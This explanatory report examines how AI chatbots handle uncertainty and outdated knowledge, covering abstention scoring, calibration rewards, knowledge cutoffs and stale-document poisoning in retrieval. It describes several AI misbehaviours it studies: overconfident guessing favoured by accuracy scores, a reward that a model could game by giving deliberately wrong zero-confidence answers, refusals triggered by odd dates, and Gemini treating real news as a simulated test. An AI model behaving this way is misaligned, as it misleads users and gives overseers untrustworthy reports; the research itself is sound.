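The rule changes which behaviour scores best. The chatbot that answered 200 benefit questions got 146 right and 54 wrong. On plain accuracy, it should answer everything and score 146 points. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, answering everything scores 146 − 162 = −16. If it answers only the 100 questions for which it states 95% confidence, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong and scores 20 points. Adding the 60 answers with a stated confidence of 75% loses 12 points, because only 70% of them were right. If 75% had been right, which is the threshold,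 adding them would have made no difference. How much the chatbot gains by abstaining therefore depends on how accurate its stated confidence is.

OpenAI's own models show the conflict between accuracy and caution. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that the older o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini also guessed and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

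In an "open rubric" question, the model can see how its answer will be scored. In an experiment with four models, having a model check its two answers for consistency lowered its accuracy on the ordinary test, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave the check out. When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers, including zero, where the model used it to choose the better of two guesses.

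### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores would discourage a cautious developer, and their arithmetic is hard to dispute. But they don't measure how developers actually choose, so it is much less certain that leaderboards are the main cause of overconfident models. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample. OpenAI released it even though it declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, which visibly lowered its accuracy, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive.

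*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading is one cause but adds that training on people's ratings also rewards confident replies, whether or not they are right. If raters prefer a chatbot that sounds sure, new benchmarks will not change that preference.

Stating the penalty is also not enough to produce good behaviour. In the 2026 experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero without the consistency check, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. Open rubrics expose this overconfidence, but developers would still have to train it away.

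Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A carer about to sign a lease won't tell the model that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good, so a model that behaves well under open rubrics may still guess when the user states no penalty. They also concede that right, wrong and "don't know" are crude categories. An answer such as "84 euros, not counting any Northern supplement" is more useful than an abstention, but it is unclear how the rule would score it.

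OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, even as models know more and search the web, because some real questions have no available answer. That is right, though if errors became rare enough, the incentive to guess would matter less. Any such test also needs an answer key, which can go out of date. A key written in March would mark 80 euros as right all year, even if the figure changed, and a model that rightly doubted it would lose the point.

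### Rewarding calibration in training

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, through developers' choices. The reward in reinforcement learning acts on the model itself, and for reasoning models it has usually had the same flaw, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani and colleagues changed it. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

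reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses only 0.25.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

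Not every proper scoring rule would give the reward the second property. With the logarithm of the confidence, another well-known proper scoring rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. A model could therefore learn to consistently give wrong answers and report zero confidence in them. The same danger exists when training rewards calibration alone, as some earlier methods did.

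Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally depends on two paragraphs, but they removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples so that the model often lacked evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Version of the model | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other sets: right | Six other sets: calibration error |
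|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Ordinary, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On the kind of question used in training, RLCR almost eliminated the error in the model's stated confidence and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. On other kinds, it more than halved the error left by ordinary training, but the remaining error was still large, at 21 points. An answer marked "80%" might have only a 60% chance of being right. On these unfamiliar kinds of question, the model also gave such high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question that the total exceeded 100%.

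Training on mathematics instead reduced the error from 26 points to 10 on mathematics problems and from 49 to 25 on other problems. Showing the model worked examples of uncertainty analysis before this training lowered these errors to 8 and 18, but accuracy outside mathematics fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% under ordinary training.

Instructing the ordinary model to consider its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model had an error of 9 even without analyzing its uncertainty, so most of the improvement evidently came from the reward.

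The experiment used a small model from 2024. An RLCR model also always answers, so whoever deploys it must still decide below what confidence to withhold an answer. Work in 2026 has extended the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of possible answers, which would suit the carer's case, where 80, 84 and 94 euros are all possible. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) has the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and keeps the Brier score in the reward. This could help when the model reads the right page but then converts a monthly amount to a weekly one incorrectly.

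### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

If ordinary rewards encourage guessing, models trained more heavily on those rewards should be worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern, at least among models from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and many leave out something essential. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

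The main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstained. A model could abstain by expressing doubt, pointing out the gap or asking for the missing detail. Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing information. Larger models did hardly any better, since Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

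To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average. It was lower even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models are strongest, and the models often invented the missing information. When one of them was allowed to reason at greater length, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

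Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed. The automatic judge that decided whether a reply counted as abstention was right on only 88% of a human-labelled sample. But the study's tests of the model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training support the same explanation, because abstention got worse at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

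The reasoning often contained doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable but then fail to decline it. If so, much of the difficulty is getting that signal from the reasoning into the answer.

Software outside the model can sometimes detect when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. Xie and colleagues compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that reasoning models tend to write in response to such questions. Their program counts these phrases as the model reasons and stops it when they become unusually frequent. The chatbot can then decline to answer or ask the user for more detail. Unlike methods based on token probabilities, this method needs only the text of the reasoning. Tests on twelve models showed the clearest benefit in mathematics.

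An easier remedy is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a system prompt, and both kinds of model abstained more often without declining many more questions that they should have answered. The researchers doubted that the prompt fixed the underlying weakness, but a company building the carer's chatbot could add one in an afternoon.

One of the datasets, FreshQA, contains questions about facts that change. The researchers treated a question as unanswerable if the right answer had changed since the model's knowledge cutoff. Models that were more accurate on the rest of the dataset tended to abstain less on these questions, apparently because knowing more about the period before the cutoff made them more likely to answer questions about what came after it.

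### Scores in late 2026

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones do much better on at least one kind of test. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark that November. It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 in the rule above. At the launch, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0.

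Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October. The two versions are not directly comparable because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. That change lowered most models' scores, so the improvement since 2025 is, if anything, larger than it looks.

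Much of the gain comes from knowing more. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

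A model can have a low hallucination rate but little factual knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The Gemini models have far more knowledge, but they can have answered no more than about 65% of the questions correctly, because Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64.

Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm an error does. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 instead of 1 and Fable 5.2 behaved the same way, it would score 43. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% could then beat it by getting only half the questions right. Once a wrong answer does about seven times as much harm as a right one does good, a user would do better to ignore all of Fable 5.2's answers to these questions than to trust them all. The questions are hard by design, so the error rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Fable 5.2 might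 also abstain more if the question included the higher penalty.

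## Does a model know how old its own knowledge is?

Training does not attach dates to what a model learns. A model that gives the carer's rate as 80 euros has no record of whether the figure came from last month's pages or from pages five years old. The developer's published knowledge cutoff helps only partly, because it is one date for everything the model learned.

### Old copies outnumber new ones

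People keep writing about an event for years. When a developer stops collecting data, the most recent events have little more than their first news reports, while older events also have reviews, histories and thousands of passing mentions. Web collections also contain many old copies of pages that have since changed.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the effect of those copies. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages, collected monthly versions of each from April 2016 to April 2023, and tested which month's versions a model predicted best. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words of a text. They called the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

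Models trained on the Pile dataset had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the dataset includes three times. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched that data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from web crawls, which pick up old copies on other sites. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

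The result was different for New York Times articles, which describe new events instead of replacing earlier text. On these articles, the tested models' perplexity began to rise in early 2020, about when their training data ended. A published cutoff is therefore a better guide to whether a model has learned of an event than to whether it has the latest version of a frequently revised fact, such as a benefit rate.

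van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared effective cutoffs from this method with the actual end of the training data for 13 models. The two were 2.71 years apart on average. They treat the gap as an error, which is fair if the aim is to find when collection stopped. But Cheng and colleagues set out to find which version of Wikipedia a model had mainly absorbed, and for a user that is often the more important date.

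### Measured cutoffs of 2026 models

For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that first became public that month. They had models answer without search, then fitted a curve to the results with a high level, a decline and a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. To check how stable this estimate was, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions.

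| Model | Released | Published cutoff | Measured boundary | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026, but January 2025 for some subjects | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
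| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | None | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | None | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |

OpenAI's two models retained some knowledge from after their published cutoffs. For GPT-6 Astra, this is consistent with the company's EU summary, which states that web crawling continued into May. The extra knowledge does not harm the carer, but it matters to researchers who test whether a model can forecast events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events after its published cutoff, and suggests the release date as a safer limit.

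The exact matches for the two Claude models offer limited reassurance, because the boundary is the month by which accuracy has already fallen to its low level. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its published cutoff. The boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to June for industries and supply chains and August for economic data and policy.

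Differences of a month or two between subjects may be noise. Haiku 4.5 got only 37% of the questions right in January 2025 and 27% in February, where guessing would get 25%. A separate test on the earnings of 50 large US companies showed a much clearer drop for GPT-5.6 Sol, which recalled 87% of the results published before its decline began and 31% of those published after its boundary.

### Why training cannot supply today's date

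Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, nine months before the date Anthropic had published, and that Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 when the published date was August 2023. Training data contains little text about the most recent months, which probably explains much of this error. A developer can train a model to state the right date, and a version of GPT-4o did give the one in OpenAI's documentation, but a single date can't show how current the model's knowledge is on each subject.

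Even a model with an exact record of its training cutoff could not work out today's date from it, because its weights are the same on the day of release as they are two years later. The cutoff gives only the earliest possible date.

Models behave as if the present were roughly when their training data ends. Van Adrichem and colleagues had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the first year for which a present- or future-tense verb was more likely than a past-tense one. Averaged over 13 models, that year was within ten months of the end of the training data.

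Software therefore has to supply the date. According to Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, many open models come with a template that puts the computer's current date into hidden text before the user's message. In Llama 3.2, the date appears just below the model's knowledge cutoff. Zahran and colleagues searched for harmful dates and found some, far outside 2024–2026, that made two Llama models refuse ordinary questions, which lowered accuracy by up to 36.5 percentage points. The dates that a faulty clock is likely to send, in 1970 and 2000, did much less harm.

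Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's own apps start each conversation with text that gives the model up-to-date information, but that updates to this text do not reach developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API). A company that builds the carer's chatbot through the API should supply the date itself.

Telling a model the date only partly works. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a date in the system prompt, the year that models gave when asked changed in 94.6% of tests, but the year implied by their verbs changed in only 1.7%. These were mostly small open models, but *ViAdminShift* (2026) found a related problem in current ones. It tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Many that could describe the reform when a question named it still used the old administrative divisions when asked about a place without mention of it.

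With no date in the prompt, 12 of the 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time for places that the reform had merged into others. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, did so 6% to 70% of the time, and adding a date after the reform lowered their rates to between 0% and 38%. Users cannot predict this kind of error from a model's training cutoff, because the training data includes the new fact and the model still gives the old one.

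Willison reports that Anthropic also had to state in Claude 4.6's system prompt that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that line, the model would deny that he was president, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Yet Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for both 4.6 models, seven months after the inauguration.

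### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can also reject the date it is given. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, and that it refused to accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look up current information.

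Search did not fully solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), a blog post from February, quotes the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro, which had both search results and the date. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model gave the right name, but its reasoning described the 2026 news pages as resembling "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the vice president, it called the results "almost certainly simulated" and took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test.

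These are one user's examples, and jefftk found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable. The risk is that a model will attach a warning to current information and not to outdated information. In the vice-president example, the model planned to add a disclaimer to real news if it seemed necessary. A chatbot that reasoned this way about the ministry's new page might give last year's 80 euros without any warning, then present the correct 84 euros as hypothetical.

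### Outdated answers and invented ones

A model may repeat an old fact confidently, so it would help if its internal activity differed when the fact had changed. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They asked each model the same 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They took the dates on which each post or company changed hands from Wikidata, a public database.

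Elbadry and colleagues counted a fact as "drifted" if its answer in April 2026 differed from its answer at the model's cutoff. They sorted wrong answers about drifted facts into three groups, shown here with answers from Llama 2.

| Group | Question | Model's answer | Right answer | Status of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale recall | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | Left the post before the model's cutoff |
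| Obsolete-current | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | Held the post at the cutoff |
| Confabulation | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | Matches no holder on record |

The 80-euro rate would usually be obsolete-current, because it was correct when the training data ended. Stale recall is stranger, because the answer was already out of date by then. One would expect this if the training data contained more old text than new.

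Confabulations were the most common of the three. The study's counts for all six models add up to 2,139 confabulations, 454 cases of stale recall and 396 obsolete-current answers. Some of the confabulated names may belong to real former holders missing from Wikidata, but small models evidently invent a name more often than they repeat an old one.

The researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict drift from the network's activity as the model began its answer. They tested the probe on facts it had not seen in training, and only on questions about years after the model's cutoff, so that it could not rely on changes being more likely in recent years. Given one drifted and one unchanged fact, the probe scored the drifted one higher 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on confidence, agreement among repeated answers or signs of correctness averaged 49%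 to 56%, where chance is 50%.

Stale recall accounts for most of that difference, because a model can give the same outdated name every time. An entropy threshold, which flags answers with widely spread token probabilities, missed 55% of the stale answers. Nearly a third of them had lower entropy than the typical correct answer.

A second probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation in 89% to 99% of pairs. The lowest figure, for Qwen 2.5, is very rough because that model produced only 18 cases of stale recall. The test also excluded obsolete-current answers, so it is weaker evidence for cases like the carer's.

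### How far the drift signal carries

No model can contain news from after its cutoff, so the probe presumably detects how likely a fact is to have changed. A formula can estimate that without looking inside the model:

chance of change = 1 − exp(−ρ × t)

ρ is the number of times a year the fact changed before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since the cutoff. On facts with at least one earlier change, the formula ranked 71% of pairs correctly and the probe 91%. On facts with no earlier change, the formula could do no better than chance, while the probe ranked 78% correctly. Both beat every confidence-based method in the study.

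Elbadry and colleagues also asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. They read this as evidence that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. The result is suggestive, but each model had its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff, so some of the difference may come from the labels.

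It is unknown how far these results apply to larger models, which Elbadry and colleagues leave to future work, along with legislation and medical guidelines. The probe did slightly better on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (83%) than with 9 billion (80%), so there is no sign that the signal strengthens with size, though two models cannot establish a trend. Outsiders cannot run the test on GPT-6 Astra or Claude because it requires access to the network's internal activity. The developers could run it, and they would need only a rough idea of the cutoff, since the method still worked well when the researchers allowed for an error of a year either way.

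### Separate checks for confidence and age

For a fact that does not change back, the chance that a model's remembered answer is right today is roughly the chance that it was right at the training cutoff times the chance that the fact has not changed since. Better calibration on settled facts improves only the model's estimate of the first chance.

Suppose the model is well calibrated and 95% sure that the rate is 80 euros, its training data ended last June, and the rate changes about once a year. By 8 April, the formula gives a 54% chance that the rate has changed, so the answer has about a 44% chance of being right. Even that is too high if the change always comes in early April, because the old rate is then almost certainly wrong. A developer who knew the schedule could build it into the check.

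Uncertain knowledge and outdated knowledge also need different warnings. "I'm not sure of the figure" would mislead the carer, because the model remembers last year's rate correctly. From "The rate was 80 euros last June and usually changes in April", the carer can see what to look up. Software could trigger this second kind of warning for any question about a price, a rule or who holds an office, however confident the model is.

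### Published dates and search

Developers' published dates make only part of this possible. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic gives the same month for Fable 5.2. Anthropic also distinguishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff" from a "training data cutoff", which for Haiku 4.5 were February and July 2025 respectively. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as both cutoffs for that model.

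Publishing two dates is better than publishing one, but ordinary users may see the less cautious date. Anthropic's help page gives July 2025 as the "knowledge cutoff" of Haiku 4.5, five months after both the reliable date and the boundary that Li and colleagues measured. Other developers could usefully copy Google's practice of giving a separate date for some subjects. Qwen and DeepSeek had published no cutoff for the models that Li and colleagues tested.

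The cutoff matters less when the model searches the web. Users can chat in Claude's apps with web search on or off, and an organisation's administrator can disable the search tool for developers who use the API. An anonymous blog post, The AI Downside's *Gemini Often Won't Search the Web* (2026), claims that Gemini often answers questions about current matters from memory without telling the user. Its evidence is posts in Google's help forum, a leaked system prompt and users' tests, which cannot establish how often this happens.

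A system that searches only when the model is unsure will tend to skip the questions where the model confidently remembers an old fact. Elbadry and colleagues compared several such methods, allowing each to look up 20% of the questions. The best caught 34% of the errors caused by changed facts, and the drift probe caught 66%. Until developers build a check like the drift probe, an interface could at least show beside each answer whether the assistant searched. The software can record this without judging whether the answer is current.

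## Can a system tell that a source it has found is out of date?

A search can give the carer's chatbot a page written after its knowledge cutoff, but it can also return last year's ministry page. If the model's training data includes the new rate, it may still rely on the old page and get wrong an answer it would have got right without searching.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often this happens, using 317 questions whose right answer had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 on the policies of online platforms and 60 on software. In one medical example, the standard advice was once to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump normally. Each question has two short documents in the same format, both drawn from official sources that carry a date. One supports the current answer, and the other,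 which is stale, supports the old one.

The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the ones the model got right. They then added the old document and asked again. Their measure, the poisoning rate, is

poisoning rate = right answers that the old document turns wrong / answers that were right without it

A model that never knew the current answer therefore does not count as poisoned.

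### How often the old document wins

On the medical questions, the old document turned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's right answers wrong and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's, even when the prompt gave only the document's year and content. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The samples were small, at 53 and 51 questions, but in each model the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

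The next table gives the rates for all four subjects. The prompt for the four open models included that instruction and described the document as the "most current" one.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% (37 of 56) | 20% (12 of 60) | 29% (11 of 38) | 42% (20 of 48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% (58 of 64) | 35% (26 of 75) | 17% (7 of 42) | 41% (21 of 51) |
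| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% (39 of 51) | 62% (34 of 55) | 35% (17 of 48) | 54% (20 of 37) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% (47 of 55) | 61% (33 of 54) | 25% (12 of 48) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (74 of 83) | 26% (12 of 46) | 11% (2 of 18) | 13% (2 of 15) |

GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, had the highest accuracy without a document, at 92% to 100%. One old document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine (89%). Ahmed and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for GPT-5.5, so comparing this figure with the 30% and 37% found with the neutral prompt does not show that newer models are easier to mislead. The GPT-5.5 samples in software and platform policy are too small to give more than a rough estimate.

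The four open models date from 2024, and larger versions were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones. The documents were also very short, containing little more than a year and a recommendation. A real web page might have a banner marking it as archived, or its date might appear only at the bottom of a long text, so the rates on real pages could be lower or higher.

When six open models received the current document for each medical question, none of their right answers became wrong, and they corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. The presence of a document therefore does not by itself explain the errors, and the models follow a bad document about as readily as a good one.

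A model told to follow the document is doing what the developer asked, and developers have a good reason to ask, because a model's memory is often older than the document. The neutral rates are therefore the fairer measure of the model's own judgement, while the higher ones show the harm a fairly ordinary instruction can do. Llama 3.1 8B got about 56 of the 87 medical questions right alone, 86 with the current document and, assuming the old document never helped it, 19 with the old one. On those figures, the instruction still improves accuracy overall if fewer than about 45% of the retrieved documents are out of date. But the users who receive the old documents are worse off than if the system had never searched, and they cannot tell this from the answer.

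### One document, two dates

A model might follow an old document because it fails to detect that the document is old, or because it detects this and follows the document anyway. To separate these explanations, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources stated exactly when the old rule stopped applying. For each reversal, they showed the model the same document, question and two possible answers twice, changing only the date of the question from a day when the old rule still applied to a day after it had ended. A model that accounted for the change in date would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second.

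The score is the share of old answers before the change minus the share after it. A perfect score is 100 points, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

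The two large models switched answers on 6 or 7 of the 50 questions when they had only the dates. Qwen2.5 72B switched on all 50 when the prompt stated when the rule had stopped applying, and Llama 3.1 70B switched on 47 or 50, depending on the format. The small models improved much less.

This test is easy in one respect, because when a source states its end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that the models are comparing dates. When the researchers copied the internal activity for the question's date from one prompt into the other, the model's preference changed accordingly. The parts of the network responsible also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models seem to have no special ability to detect outdated sources, but the large ones can compare dates well.

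Ordinary software can also compare dates, so a system that records when each document stopped applying can do the check itself and give the model the result. It should still keep expired documents, because a carer claiming arrears for March, for example, needs the rate that applied then.

Asking a model whether a document is still current is unreliable. In a separate test on the medical documents, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 old ones superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5 7B called 76 of the old ones uncertain and only one superseded. Neither label did much to prevent wrong answers. Of the 53 questions Llama had answered correctly on its own, it got 35 wrong when told to follow a document it had separately labelled superseded. A model's ability to flag an old document when asked may therefore have no effect on what it tells the user.

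### What a source record should contain

US administrative law has a clear example of a rule with a known end date. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means.

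Suppose a law student asks a chatbot in December 2026 whether a court must accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and the search returns a well-written guide from 2019. The guide was accurate when it was published, and its publication date alone does not show that the law has changed since. A record with four dated fields would show the change.

| Field | The 2019 legal guide | Last year's ministry page on the carer's benefit |
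|---|---|---|
| Published | 4 March 2019 | 20 March last year |
| Effective from | 25 June 1984 (*Chevron*) | 6 April last year |
| Superseded by | *Loper Bright*, 28 June 2024 | The 84-euro rate, from 6 April this year |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 | 8 April this year |

The answer to the student could then read: "No, the Supreme Court ended that rule on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. The 2019 guide I found describes the earlier law. I last checked its status on 1 December 2026." The answer to the carer could read: "The national rate has been 84 euros since 6 April. The page showing 80 euros gives the rate that applied until 5 April."

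Software can often copy the first two fields from the source. The third, "superseded by", is harder to fill because the 2019 guide was written five years before the decision that replaced it. The publisher or whoever maintains the index has to add that information later. An empty "superseded by" field can mean that the rule still applies or that nobody has looked. The date of the last check distinguishes the two, and a system that has never checked should leave that date blank and tell the user it has not checked.

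The third field sometimes needs a note as well as a date. In *Loper Bright*, the Court also said that it was not reopening earlier cases decided under *Chevron*. A chatbot that treated all of those decisions as invalid would make the opposite mistake, marking current law as out of date.

Outdated intelligence may have contributed to the deaths of more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, although the headline names only AI. AI's role is disputed,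 and Palantir, whose Maven system the military used to select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November elections, and Newsweek reported that it had still not released them by 26 November. No official account establishes whether the software showed anyone how old the intelligence was.

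### Ranking search results by date

Most web pages have no such record, but many have a date, and a system can use it to put newer documents first. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It scores each document as

score = 0.5 × relevance + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × S

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. S is 1 if the text explicitly mentions replacing an earlier rule and 0 otherwise.

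Suppose last year's ministry page has a relevance of 0.9 to the carer's question, while the new page has a relevance of 0.6 but includes a notice that it replaces the old rate. The old page scores 0.45 and the new one 0.90, so the new page ranks first. Now suppose the ministry redesigns its website and the software swaps the two dates by mistake. The old page then ranks first, with a score of 0.95 to the new page's 0.40.

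In the study's test, each question had one current document and two old ones. With accurate dates, re-ranking cut the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. For GPT-4o on legal questions, the rate fell only from 70% to 61%. Without dates, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first, which was worse than ranking by relevance alone.

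In an earlier, more idealised version of the experiment, simply preferring the newest document reduced poisoning to zero. Ahmed and colleagues rightly do not treat that as a realistic estimate, because that version assumed the current document was always present and correctly dated.

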